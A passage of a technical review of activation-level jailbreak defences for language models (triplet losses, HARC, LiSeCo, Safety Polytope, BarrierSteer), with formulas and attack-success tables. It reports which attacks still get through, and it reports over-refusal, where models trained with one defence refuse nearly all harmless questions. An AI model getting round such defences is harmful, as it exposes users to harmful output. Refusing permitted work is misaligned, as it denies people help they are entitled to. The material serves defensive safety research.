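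| Position of u′ | Rerouting loss | RepBend's push term | Harmful triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), not moved | 1 | 0 | 11.2 |
| (4, 3) | 0.8 | −1.5 | 6 |
| (0, 3) | 0 | −2.5 | 2 |
| (0, 6), at the centre | 0 | −3.6 | 0 |
| (0, −300), far off | 0 | −150 | 10 |

The last row of the table shows the effect of the pull. The rerouting loss is the same for the distant state as for the centre, and RepBend's push term is by far the lowest at the distant state. The triplet loss, which includes the pull, is almost as high there as it is for not moving at all.

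The harmful loss is zero wherever u′ is at least m_h closer to c than to u, so u′ need not end up near c. That region extends indefinitely on the far side of c, and a state at (0, 300) would also have zero loss. But once the loss is zero, moving farther can't reduce it, so the margin removes the need to stop training at exactly the right step.

The centre also moves during training. By the triangle inequality, d(u′, u) − d(u′, c) cannot exceed d(u, c), so the harmful loss can reach zero only if c is at least m_h away from u. Because c is the average of the moving activations, training has to move the whole group that far from the old harmful states. In the experiments, m_h was 1,500 and m_b was 500, and the distance measure combined ordinary and cosine distance. The losses determine how far c must be from other states, but not what kind of answer the model gives there. Simko and colleagues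 hoped that a common centre would encourage uniform replies such as refusals, but they warn that the model may still become incoherent if it mistakes a benign input for a harmful one. Like attraction, the method pulls activations toward a target and has a stopping point, but it has no independent test of whether the target is acceptable.

### Circuit breakers and RepBend as special cases

Simko and colleagues show that their formula covers the earlier methods, if the user may choose a different distance for each term and set some of them to zero. For circuit breakers, remove the pull by setting d(u′, c) to zero. Use cosine distance, 1 − cos(u, u′), for the push, and set the margin to 1. The harmful loss becomes

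max(0, 0 − (1 − cos(u, u′)) + 1) = max(0, cos(u, u′)),

which is exactly the rerouting loss. On the benign side, removing the push from c and setting the margin to zero leaves only the distance between b′ and b, which is the retain loss.

RepBend needs another step because S compares pairs of activations instead of comparing each one with a centre. Rescale the n activations to length one and call their average μ. The sum of all their dot products, including each vector with itself, is n²‖μ‖². Removing the n self-products and dividing by the number of pairs gives

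S = (n‖μ‖² − 1)/(n − 1).

The average cosine similarity between these vectors and μ is ‖μ‖, so their average cosine distance from μ is D = 1 − ‖μ‖. S rises exactly when D falls. Pulling the activations toward one another is therefore the same goal as pulling them toward a common centre, although the strength of the pull can differ.

RepBend's harmful terms then have the same form as a triplet loss, a distance from the centre minus a distance from the old position. A triplet loss has no stopping point if its margin is so large that the expression inside the maximum stays positive throughout training. The margin then only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. RepBend is therefore a triplet loss that never reaches its margin, apart from the strength of its pull and its use of refusals in S. Neither older method explicitly pushes benign activations away from the new harmful ones.

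### Testing the pull separately

The argument about special cases also suggests an experiment in which the terms are added one at a time. Simko and colleagues trained four versions of Llama-3-8B on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples. The first version pushed harmful activations away from their old positions, up to the margin, and kept benign ones in place. The second added the pull toward c, and the third added the push between benign activations and c. For the fourth, they also trained small modules that altered the model's activations to bring out harmful answers, and used the resulting states as harder training examples.

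The table gives attack success rates in percent, followed by accuracy on school mathematics. GCG is an adaptive attack on the text of the prompt. The embedding attack changes the model's input vectors directly, which requires access to the model itself. Its figures count the most harmful result from six settings. StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier are automated judges.

| Version | GCG, HarmBench | Embedding, HarmBench | Embedding, StrongREJECT | Mathematics |
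|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| Published circuit breakers | 3 | 90 | 29 | 75 |
| Published RepBend | 3 | 73 | 39 | 49 |
| Push only | 7 | 93 | 22 | 75 |
| Push and pull | 1 | 78 | 7 | 74 |
| Full triplet loss | 0 | 66 | 12 | 74 |
| Full loss, harder examples | 0 | 76 | 5 | 75 |

Adding the pull to the push improved all three safety measures and lowered the mathematics score by about one point. This is the cleanest evidence here that attraction helps, because the two versions share their data and most of their loss. However, the embedding attack used only 41 requests, so the fall from 22% to 7% under StrongREJECT means that harmful answers fell from nine to three. The experiment did not test the pull alone, so it does not show whether the push is still necessary.

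Pushing benign activations and c apart has a less clear benefit, since it helped in two columns and hurt in the third. Against REINFORCE-GCG, a stronger adaptive attack, the full triplet loss reduced the success rate from 52.5% to zero, while circuit breakers reduced it to 13.75% and RepBend to 11.25%. The triplet loss with harder training examples reduced it to 3.75%, so these examples helped mainly against embedding attacks as measured by StrongREJECT.

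The difference between the judges is large because the HarmBench classifier often counts an answer as harmful based on its first words, even if the rest is nonsense, while StrongREJECT scores how harmful the answer's content is. For defences that work by breaking off an answer midway, which one looks best can therefore depend on the judge. On Mistral, for example, the triplet loss did better than circuit breakers against embedding attacks under StrongREJECT (34% versus 41%) but worse under HarmBench (98% versus 85%).

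Simko and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar formats. They rewrote harmful texts in other languages and with irregular capital letters, then compared how far training had moved the activations of the rewritten and original texts. In the worst case for each text, the rewritten version's activation moved on average 63% as far as the original's with published circuit breakers, 70% with the push-only version, 78% with the pull and 80% with the full loss. A common centre seems to make the movement more consistent across formats. General knowledge scores stayed close to the original model's, but the evaluation did not test for over-refusal, which the other capability tests could easily miss.

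### Pulling toward refusal

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, choose a destination with a known meaning. They estimate a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction as differences in means, and train the model so that harmful requests produce activations along both. If p_harm and p_ref are an activation's cosine similarities with these directions, the losses for harmful and harmless requests are

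L_harmful = max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

L_harmless = max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref).

The first formula sets a target region within 60 degrees of the direction, where the cosine similarity is at least 0.5. This is attraction in the full sense, because the region represents refusal and the loss is zero inside it. The harmless loss also has a target region, on the other side. HARC applies the same losses to the beginning of the answer, because some attacks hide the harmful intent until the model starts to write. It also trains the model on refusal text and penalises changes to its predictions on harmless text.

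Chua and colleagues compared HARC with retrained versions of circuit breakers and RepBend under four fixed attacks. The table gives the average attack score, the share of harmless XSTest questions refused, and average capability. The attack score is a judge's average harmfulness rating, rescaled to 0–100.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43 / 11 / 67 | 63 / 9 / 71 |
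| Circuit breakers | 12 / 11 / 67 | 51 / 6 / 70 |
| RepBend | 8 / 88 / 55 | 2 / 100 / 46 |
| HARC | 9 / 4 / 67 | 13 / 3 / 72 |

RepBend has the lowest attack scores because the model stopped answering almost everything that sounded dangerous, including harmless questions. However, Chua and colleagues wrote their own version of RepBend, which differs from the published method by squaring the distances in the loss. The reward for moving a harmful activation therefore grows faster the farther the activation has already moved. The result shows more about how badly an unbounded push can go wrong than about how RepBend itself performs.

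Circuit breakers transferred poorly to Qwen even after Chua and colleagues trained them for longer and tried other layers. HARC lowered the attack scores of both models and left them refusing fewer harmless questions than the originals did. Some of this advantage may come from its training on refusals and its strong penalty for changing predictions on harmless prompts, rather than from the pull. Llama trained on the same refusals without the pull or the penalty had a higher attack score of 16 and refused 24% of the XSTest questions. The comparison did not include the triplet loss.

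One attack, CodeAttack, still scored 29 on Llama and 34 on Qwen against HARC. Its prompts produce activations close to those of benign prompts and nearly perpendicular to both directions. Chua and colleagues attribute the weak result to a lack of training signal for such activations, but the gradient of a cosine is largest when the vectors are perpendicular. More likely, the training set contained nothing similar, so the model never learned to move these activations. They did not test adaptive attacks, and they report that someone with access to the weights can quickly remove the defence by training the model further.

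## Projecting activations onto a learned safe set

HARC uses its target regions only during training. A developer could instead use such a region while the model runs, moving any activation outside it to the nearest point inside, much as a safety filter corrects a robot's commands. But nobody can define the region from first principles, so the developer has to learn it from examples.

### One flat boundary per layer

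The simplest version needs only a linear probe. In Linear Semantic Control, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2026), in *LiSeCo*, train a probe at each layer to estimate the probability that a text has an unwanted attribute, such as toxicity:

P(unwanted) = σ(w·h), with σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

The developer chooses the highest acceptable probability, p. Since σ(s) always rises with s, the condition σ(w·h) ≤ p means the same as

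w·h ≤ b, with b = ln(p/(1 − p)).

The safe set is therefore a half-space, and the smallest correction has the same form as in a robot's safety filter. When the reading w·h is above b, the edit moves the state directly against w by a distance of (w·h − b)/‖w‖:

h′ = h − (max(0, w·h − b)/‖w‖²) w.

Take w = (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2, and h = (2, 1). The reading is 4, so the probe considers the text 98% likely to be toxic. With p = 0.1 the boundary is at −2.2, and the formula moves the state to (0.14, −1.48), where the probe gives exactly 10%. The length of the edit depends on p:

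| Highest acceptable probability | Boundary b | Length of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | −2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.005 | −5.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.00000001 | −18.4 | 11.2 |

Every edit in the table is the smallest that reaches its safe set, but the last is more than five times as large as the first. So projection prevents over-steering only if the boundary is well placed.

LiSeCo solves this problem separately at each layer. Finding the optimal edits across all layers would require accounting for how each edit changes later activations, and that joint problem has no closed-form solution.

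### LiSeCo's tests

Cheng and Amo Alonso tried the method on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. They used it to reduce toxicity and negative sentiment, and to make the models continue English text in Spanish. The probes were about 90% accurate for toxicity, 80% for sentiment and nearly 100% for language.

After the edits, the probe readings fell within the chosen range, as the formula guarantees. The effect on the text was less exact, as lower values of p reduced toxicity and negativity but even extreme values did not eliminate either. LiSeCo did about as well as the best rival steering methods while keeping the text natural, and it left already harmless continuations mostly unchanged. This is early evidence, since the toxicity test used fewer than 200 prompts per model, none of them adversarial attacks.

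Editing several layers worked much better than editing one. With edits at a single middle layer, the average probability that a continuation was in Spanish was 0.78 on Llama, 0.57 on Mistral and 0.46 on Gemma. Editing every layer from the eighth onward raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99. This fits Finlayson and colleagues' finding that later layers partly undo an artificial change.

*Target-Language Generation in Multilingual Models* (Michaelov, Amo Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) reports a larger test, in which eight models finished short stories in a different language from the opening. An answer counted as a success if it was in the right language, well formed and closer in meaning to the sensible ending than to an implausible one. LiSeCo beat a difference-in-means vector on five models, roughly tied on one and lost on two. It also needed less tuning, since a single value of p,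 10⁻⁸, worked best for most models. That threshold is very strict, so LiSeCo may have succeeded partly by moving activations fairly far.

Cheng and Amo Alonso show that the guarantee would extend from activations to text if the probe gave every possible activation the same score as the text that the remaining layers would produce from it. They acknowledge that this rarely holds in practice. A probe can be accurate on ordinary activations and still be wrong about edited ones.

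### Safety as a set of budgets

Harm takes many forms, and one flat boundary may not separate all of them from safe text. Chen and colleagues use several boundaries in their method, SaP (Safety Polytope). A polytope is a shape with flat faces, or facets, such as a cube.

Their motivation comes from constrained Markov decision processes, a standard model of repeated choices under limits. At each step an agent in some state takes an action, which brings a reward r and several kinds of cost c₁, c₂ and so on. The agent should

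maximise E[Σ γᵗ r] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cⱼ] ≤ ξⱼ for every j,

where E is the average over random outcomes, γ gives later steps less weight, and ξⱼ is the budget for cost j. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. One cost might measure incitement to violence and another the disclosure of private data. Every budget is a hard constraint.

Suppose each cost is a weighted sum of features of the text, cⱼ = φⱼ·f. The expected total cost is then φⱼ·F, where F is the expected total of the features, and each budget defines a half-space φⱼ·F ≤ ξⱼ. If two ways of behaving have safe totals F₁ and F₂, any mixture of them is safe too, because

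φⱼ·(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₂) = λ(φⱼ·F₁) + (1 − λ)(φⱼ·F₂) ≤ ξⱼ

for any λ between 0 and 1. Earlier work that Chen and Krause co-wrote used this property to build a cautious safe set from examples of safe behaviour alone.

Applying the idea to activations is only an analogy, because F describes average behaviour over whole texts, while an activation is a single state at one layer. A point halfway between two safe activations may be unsafe, and the model may never produce it.

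### Learning the facets

SaP first passes the activation through a concept encoder, a single layer that computes z = max(0, Ah + c) for a learned matrix A and vector c. It turns the 4,096 numbers of a Llama2-7B activation into 16,384 features, and training pushes most of these to zero. The aim is to give different kinds of harm separate features, since a single number in h often responds to several unrelated concepts. The safe set is every state that satisfies

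φₖ·z ≤ ξₖ for every facet k = 1, …, K.

The facets are flat in z, but the encoder bends them in h. Tran and colleagues presumably mean the flatness in z when they list linear boundaries among SaP's limitations.

For training data, Chen and colleagues recorded the activation at layer 20 for every token of the models' answers to adversarial prompts. If an answer was unsafe, they labelled all its tokens unsafe, including any harmless opening words. The encoder and facets then learn together by minimising

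L = Σ_safe Σₖ max(0, κ + φₖ·z − ξₖ) + Σ_unsafe max(0, κ − φₐ·z + ξₐ) + λ_z‖z‖₁² + λ_φ‖φ‖².

The first term penalises any safe state that does not satisfy all K inequalities by at least a margin κ. An unsafe state needs to violate only one inequality by that margin, so the second term uses only the facet a that the procedure assigns to that state. The third term penalises the sum of the features, ‖z‖₁, which keeps most of them at zero. The last term keeps the facet weights small, which widens the gap between the safe and unsafe examples because κ corresponds to a distance of κ/‖φₖ‖ in feature space.

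For example, suppose the inequalities are z₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ ≤ 1, with a margin of κ = 0.5. If the state (0.8, 1.4) is labeled safe, it adds 0.3 to the loss for the first facet and 0.9 for the second. If it is labeled unsafe and assigned to the second facet, it adds only 0.1, because it already violates that inequality by 0.4, which is almost the full margin.

The procedure first assigns each unsafe state to the facet it violates most. To avoid assigning every state to the same facet, it then reassigns randomly chosen states to other facets they violate, keeping a change if it spreads the assignments more evenly. It stops when the entropy of the assignments, a measure of this spread, reaches ½ log₂ K, where K is the number of facets. This target is modest, because an even split over only √K facets would meet it. With 30 facets, that is between five and six. This may help explain why Chen and colleagues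 found that many facets rarely became active.

### Correcting a state

Before each new token, SaP checks the current activation. If it violates an inequality, the method looks for the nearest acceptable one:

minimise ‖h′ − h‖₁ subject to φₖ·z(h′) ≤ ξₖ for every k.

The distance here is the sum of the absolute changes to individual coordinates, which favours large changes to a few coordinates over small changes to many. In the LiSeCo example with p = 0.1, the shortest edit by this measure changes only the second coordinate, from 1 to −2.87.

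With several facets and a bent boundary there is no simple formula, so SaP takes 100 gradient steps on a penalised version. Writing vₖ = φₖ·z(h′) − ξₖ for the amount by which the state exceeds limit k, it minimises

‖h′ − h‖₁ + λ_unsafe Σ max(0, vₖ) + λ_safe Σ min(0, vₖ).

This differs from a true projection because a penalty that is too weak leaves the state outside the safe set, as with the robot approaching a wall.

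The final term instead rewards moving deeper into the safe set when λ_safe is positive, because vₖ is negative there. Chen and colleagues set λ_safe to zero for Ministral-8B and 0.0001 for Llama2-7B, but to 5,000 for Qwen2-1.5B, where λ_unsafe was only 10. On Qwen2 the objective therefore did little to stop the search at the boundary, and the method worked more like a strong push than the formal problem suggests.

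### SaP's results

Chen and colleagues tested these three models against nine attacks. For each model, they trained SaP on 80% of the prompts from the three most successful attacks, excluding Adaptive Attack, which they kept for the final test. They trained and tested with five random seeds. The table gives average attack success rates in percent, without and with SaP.

| Model | Eight other attacks | Adaptive Attack | All nine |
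|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 7.0 → 0.05 | 60 → 2 | 12.92 → 0.26 |
| Ministral-8B | 50.2 → 1.7 | 100 → 14 | 55.77 → 3.25 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 18.5 → 0.8 | 100 → 100 | 27.57 → 11.81 |

SaP blocked nearly all the other attacks, including kinds not in its training data. On Qwen2, Adaptive Attack still succeeded every time, which accounts for almost all of the remaining 11.81% average success rate. On the other two models, the result for Adaptive Attack was identical with all five seeds. The paper does not describe re-optimising the prompts against the steered models, so an attacker who targeted SaP itself might do better.

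MMLU accuracy barely changed, slipping from 45.8% to 45.7% on Llama2 and from 63.4% to 63.3% on Ministral, and it stayed at 52.7% on Qwen2. Conversation-quality scores rose on Llama2 and Ministral but fell from 6.0 to 5.5 out of 10 on Qwen2. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to noise in the automated judges. They did not test for over-refusal.

A comparison with refusal shows why steering largely preserved MMLU accuracy. Chen and colleagues also used the same polytope to replace the next token with "Sorry" whenever a state was unsafe. This stopped slightly more attacks than steering on all three models, but it cut Ministral's MMLU accuracy from 63.4% to 28.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The polytope must have flagged a large share of harmless exam questions. Steering edited the states on those questions too, but the edits seldom changed the answer. This is good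 evidence for correcting unsafe states instead of refusing, since a false alarm does much less harm when it triggers only a small correction.

### How many facets, and what the encoder adds

Attack success fell quickly as Chen and colleagues added facets, then levelled off at about 20 facets on Llama2 and 30 on the other models. Extra facets mattered less for telling safe text from unsafe. On BeaverTails, a large set of labelled questions and answers covering 14 kinds of harm, a polytope with a single facet classified 79.5–81.2% of the examples correctly, compared with 80.3–82.2% for the full polytope. Some facets specialised even though training used no category labels. One responded mainly to sexual content and another to bullying.

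In a follow-up that covers only detection, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) found that many facets in such a polytope duplicate one another. They replaced the concept encoder with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs activations from sparse features it has learned, and trained a separate polytope for each kind of harm. On Qwen3.5-9B, two facets per polytope were then enough for 12 of the 14 categories. The reduction is smaller than it sounds, because two facets for each of 14 categories make 28, about as many as SaP uses in total.

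In the same paper, Uehara and colleagues tried cones instead of flat facets. A state is unsafe if it lies within a certain angle of a cone's axis, and at 90 degrees the cone becomes an ordinary half-space. With a narrower cone, the safe set is everything outside it, so a state on the axis may have many equally close safe points. They did not test steering, so it is unclear whether this would matter.

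The concept encoder improved SaP's defence as well as its interpretability. On Ministral, seven attacks had an average success rate of 1.7% with the encoder and 51.5% without it. The undefended model's average was 47.9%, so attacks succeeded slightly more often with encoder-free steering than with no defence. On Llama2, the encoder reduced the rate from 5.9% to 0.1%. On Qwen2, the rate was below 1% either way, perhaps because its activations have only 1,536 dimensions.

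### Accurate classifiers that steer badly

Chen and colleagues also replaced the polytope with an ordinary neural classifier of about the same size and steered in the same way. The table gives each classifier's test accuracy, then the average success rate of the nine attacks after steering, both in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, polytope | Accuracy, neural classifier | Attack success, polytope | Attack success, neural classifier |
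|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 91.2 | 97.3 | 0.3 | 5.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 90.8 | 92.9 | 3.3 | 40.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 84.0 | 87.6 | 11.8 | 16.4 |

The neural classifier was more accurate but worse for steering on every model. Steering with it raised one attack's success rate on Ministral from 48% to 74%.

One likely reason is that the accuracy test uses only activations the model produced naturally, while the steering search can go anywhere to find the smallest change that satisfies the classifier. A flexible classifier may have many weak spots where a small change alters its output but not what the model writes, much as changing a few pixels can make an image classifier mislabel a picture. The sigmoid problem that Ravula and Ramesh described for robot planners could also contribute, since the search has little slope to follow where the classifier's output is close to 0 or 1. The experiment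 cannot separate these explanations, so it doesn't prove that flat facets are the better geometry in general.

Even a linear probe can be a poor guide, for a reason that is easy to calculate. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. Harmful texts average 2 units higher than harmless ones on the first, and the groups have the same average on the second, which measures the topic. The topic also affects the first coordinate, so within each group both coordinates have variance 1 and covariance 0.9. If Σ is this covariance matrix and Δμ = (2, 0) is the difference between the averages, the direction that separates the groups best is

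w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ ∝ (1, −0.9).

The probe subtracts the topic reading to cancel the topic's effect on the first coordinate. For normally distributed groups of equal size, this raises accuracy from 84% to 99%. But projection moves the state along w, so each time it lowers the first coordinate by one unit, it raises the topic coordinate by 0.9, even though harmful and harmless texts do not differ in topic. Moving along Δμ would not change the topic coordinate.

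Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this effect in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. They compared a range of directions between the covariance-adjusted probe and the mean difference, adjusting their strengths so that all of them disturbed predictions on neutral text equally. The best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They tested truthfulness and sentiment, so harmfulness remains to be tested.

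Their analysis also suggests a possible fix, which is to keep the accurate boundary but minimise θᵀΣ⁻¹θ instead of the ordinary squared length of the edit θ. This penalises movement less in directions where activations naturally vary a lot. The best edit then lies along Σw, which is parallel to the mean difference Δμ because w is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δμ. Neither LiSeCo nor SaP measures distance this way.

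*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) found a similar gap when steering which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. Steering along the direction that best separated the two cases scored only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition, while steering along the average of four probe directions scored 0.530. Setting the activation's position along that average direction, instead of adding a fixed vector, scored almost the same, at 0.522. Its main advantage was that the text stayed coherent at extreme strengths.

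### Safe by every inequality, but unfamiliar

Chen and colleagues report that SaP often made Ministral's output incoherent under attack. None of the metrics measure this: incoherent answers are seldom harmful, so they don't raise the attack success rate, and MMLU and the conversation test contain no attacks. Some of the fall in attack success rate from 55.77% to 3.25% may therefore come from answers that were useless rather than safe. The term that rewards moving deeper into the safe set cannot have caused the incoherence, since its weight for Ministral was zero.

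A geometric explanation is that the edited states satisfied the learned inequalities but were unlike anything the model normally computes. Suppose ordinary activations lie near the line on which the second coordinate is twice the first, and the safe set is all states whose first coordinate is at most 1. A harmful state at (3, 6) is on the line. The nearest safe state is (1, 6), 2 units away, but the nearest state that is both safe and on the line is (1, 2), about 4.5 units away. Projection moves the activation to (1, 6), a combination that does not occur in normal text.

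A real model leaves far more room for this. A polytope with 30 facets constrains at most 30 directions around a given state, at least until one of the encoder's features switches on or off. Llama2's activations have 4,096 dimensions, so a state can move in at least 4,066 perpendicular directions without changing any of the readings. The training loss only rewards separating the safe examples from the unsafe ones and has no term that marks the rest of the space as unacceptable.

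*Why Steering Works* (2026) models steering by assuming that ordinary activations lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. It also assumes that later layers become less reliable as an activation moves away from this surface, which would explain incoherent text. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove that, under standard assumptions about how training starts, an activation steered by adding a vector has zero probability of exactly matching one that some prompt could produce. Activation space is continuous and the set of possible prompts is countable, so almost every point in the space corresponds to no prompt.

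A steered state that matches no ordinary state exactly may still be harmless, since it could be extremely close to one. Mishra and colleagues searched for matching prompts in three models, but the candidates they found still produced clearly different activations. Their theorems do not cover projection. Later layers may partly correct an unfamiliar state, so how much a mismatch matters depends on its size and direction.

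A safe set can also include states that are ordinary but not what the developer wanted. Cheng and Amo Alonso trained their language probes only on English and Spanish. When they asked Gemma to continue European Parliament speeches in Spanish, the probability of Spanish averaged 0.61, compared with 0.91 on text like the training data, and the model often wrote in French or Portuguese. Michaelov and colleagues explain some of their failures the same way. A boundary between two languages divides all of activation space, so every other language the model can write also falls on one side or the other. A probe trained to distinguish known attacks from ordinary answers likewise assigns every new kind of text to one side, even if its training examples included nothing similar.

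## BarrierSteer and control barrier functions inside a language model

SaP's boundary is flat in its feature space, and moving one stray activation back inside takes 100 gradient steps. BarrierSteer, which Tran and colleagues released in February 2026 and later revised, instead uses neural networks to learn a curved boundary and computes the correction directly with a safety filter like those in robot control. The method changes an answer's path through activation space when the path leaves the safe set.

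### Learning barriers from labelled answers

The training data come from HarmBench. Tran and colleagues set aside 80 of its 400 harmful behaviours for testing and used nine attack methods to turn the other 320 into prompts. Each model answered its prompts, and the HarmBench classifier labelled every answer safe or unsafe. As in SaP, the researchers gave each activation at layer 20 the label of the whole answer it came from. This produced about 2.75 million labelled activations per model, of which 4% were unsafe for Llama2-7B and 54% for Ministral-8B.

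The argument for these labels is that an activation reflects everything written so far, not just the current word. But a label can also depend on text the model has yet to write, so the barriers partly learn to predict how an answer will continue. This is useful for a defence, though harmless openings add noise. The HarmBench classifier also scores the final test, so any kind of harm it misses will be absent from both the training labels and the results.

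Four separate networks each turn an activation into a single number, bₖ(h). The safe set is every state at which all four numbers are zero or more. On Qwen2-1.5B the networks have 23.6 million weights in total, slightly fewer than SaP's 25.7 million, so any advantage does not come from size. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

L = Σ_safe Σₖ max(0, −bₖ(h)) + λ Σ_unsafe max(0, minₖ bₖ(h) + ε)

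A safe state adds to the loss whenever any barrier is negative, while an unsafe state adds to it unless at least one barrier is at −ε or below. For example, if ε is 0.5 and an activation has values of 0.3 and −0.2 on two barriers, it adds 0.2 to the loss if labeled safe, or 0.3 times the weight λ if labeled unsafe. Taking the minimum over the barriers identifies the responsible one, so BarrierSteer does not need SaP's separate procedure for assigning unsafe states to facets.

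### Correcting one step of the path

Let hₜ be the activation the model has just computed and hₜ₋₁ the one at the previous token. Tran and colleagues treat the difference, u₀ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁, as the activation's velocity, with one token as the unit of time. They assume simple dynamics, dh/dt = u, in which the controller sets the velocity directly.

This assumption explains why the training loss has no term for how a barrier changes from one token to the next, unlike the loss Ravula and Ramesh used to train a latent barrier for a robot arm. If any velocity is available, then except where the gradient of b is zero, some velocity will raise b as fast as the barrier condition requires, so a smooth classifier can serve as a barrier function almost everywhere.

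If all the barriers are zero or more at hₜ, the method changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for the velocity closest to the model's own that satisfies the barrier condition:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ∇bₖ(hₜ)·u + α bₖ(hₜ) ≥ 0 for every k.

It then replaces hₜ with h′ = hₜ₋₁ + u. The strength α sets how quickly an unsafe state has to improve. With one barrier, this is the same half-space problem as in a robot's safety filter, and the solution is

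h′ = hₜ + (max(0, −Ψ)/‖∇b‖²) ∇b, where Ψ = ∇b·u₀ + αb,

with b and its gradient measured at hₜ.

### A worked example

In a simple example, the state is a single number x and the barrier is b = 1 − x, so every x up to 1 is safe. The model's proposed state is x = 3, where b is −2 and its slope is −1. The condition becomes −u − 2α ≥ 0, or u ≤ −2α.

If the previous state was 0.5, the model's own velocity is 2.5, which violates the condition. At a strength of 0.01, the nearest permitted velocity is −0.02, so the new state is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48. The table shows the results for other cases. Projection onto the safe set would give 1 in every row.

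| Previous state | Strength | Proposed state | New state | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.48 | yes |
| 0.5 | 1 | 3 | −1.5 | yes |
| 2.8 | 0.01 | 3 | 2.78 | no |
| 2.8 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | yes |
| 5 | 0.01 or 1 | 3 | 3, no change | no |

Starting from 2.8, the weaker correction leaves the state almost as unsafe as before. Unlike projection, then, BarrierSteer requires only a gradual return to safety. If each proposed state were the same as the current one, each correction at 0.01 would remove 1% of the remaining violation, and removing half would take 69 tokens. In the last row, the state is already moving toward safety fast enough, so the method makes no correction.

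The first row shows that the method still has an effect at a strength near zero. At 0.001, a state that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.498, because the condition cancels the whole step across the boundary. This may be why such a low strength cut the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen2-1.5B from 23.9% to 0.2%.

At a strength of 1, the second row overshoots the boundary by 2.5 units because the method measures the violation at 3 but starts the correction from 0.5, where there is no violation. The first version of the paper measured the barrier at the previous state. Under that rule, a strength of 1 would bring both 0.5 and 2.8 to exactly 1, the same result as projection, at least when the boundary is flat.

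### Merging several barriers

When several barriers apply at once, the quadratic program needs a numerical solver. Tran and colleagues also tried two shortcuts. Top-2 keeps only the two most violated barriers, for which an exact formula exists. Their default method merges all K barriers into one smooth function, using a formula known as Log-Sum-Exp:

B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σₖ exp(−κ bₖ(h))

The largest term in the sum comes from the lowest barrier. The whole sum is at least this term and at most K times as large, so

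minₖ bₖ − (ln K)/κ ≤ B ≤ minₖ bₖ.

If B is zero or more, every barrier is too. With four barriers and κ = 100, the setting in the main tests, B is at most 0.014 below the lowest barrier. B's gradient is a weighted average of the barriers' gradients, with the most weight on the lowest barrier. Using B leaves only one constraint, so the closed formula applies.

When κ is small, B approximates the minimum much less accurately. For two barriers at 0.5 and −0.2, B is −0.2 when κ is 100, −0.6 when κ is 1, and −69 when κ is 0.01. The correction has to be proportional to B, so a small κ can make it very large. On Gemma-2-9B, with the strength fixed at 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU accuracy from 71% to 44%.

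This matters for a second experiment, in which Tran and colleagues trained one barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them on Qwen2-1.5B at a strength of 1. Without a defence, the model gave harmful answers to 22.8% of 1,120 new prompts. Top-2 reduced this to 10.6%, the full quadratic program to 1.8%, and Log-Sum-Exp with κ = 0.01 to 0.9%. Linear barriers did worse with every rule (8.9% with the quadratic program, for example), which supports using curved ones.

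The paper explains that a low κ takes more of the barriers into account. But with 14 barriers, this κ can put B up to 264 below the lowest barrier value. Unless the barrier values themselves run into the hundreds, the method pushes flagged states extremely hard. At κ = 50, where B is close to that lowest value, harmful answers rose to 7.6%.

Barriers trained on one category also reduced harmful answers in others. The one trained only on copyright prompts reduced harmful answers across all 14 categories to 5.7%, and the one for defamation reduced them to 3.0%. The categories may share a representation of harm, or steering at a strength of 1 may make this small model refuse almost anything, as it did in the main tests. The results for the 14 categories cover only harmful answers, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

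### Speed

Merging the barriers also keeps the method fast. As the number of barriers grew from 4 to 60, the time for one correction on Qwen2-1.5B rose from 1.3 to 8.8 milliseconds with Log-Sum-Exp, but from 25 to 275 milliseconds with the full quadratic program. In the first version's timings, SaP took 191 milliseconds per correction, 31 times as long as the merged barrier.

The difference is smaller for complete answers, because running the model takes most of the time and SaP optimises only the states it flags. On one set of prompts, generation took 35 seconds without a defence, 39 with BarrierSteer and 102 with SaP. BarrierSteer's extra 12% is probably acceptable in most uses, but SaP's nearly threefold slowdown often would not be.

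### What the safety theorem covers

Tran and colleagues prove a theorem about the merged barrier. It assumes that the barriers are smooth and that, over one step, the activation moves as the simple dynamics predict. The barrier condition then gives

B(h′) ≥ e^(−α) B(h).

If B is positive, it stays positive, so a safe state remains safe. If B is negative, the violation shrinks by at least 1% per step at a strength of 0.01, and by at least 63% at a strength of 1. The first version of the paper presented this as a safety guarantee for the language model. The revised abstract makes the guarantees conditional on the barriers capturing the intended safety property. In a list of questions and answers, Tran and colleagues also state that the method gives no worst-case guarantee and that one correction may not bring a state inside the safe set.

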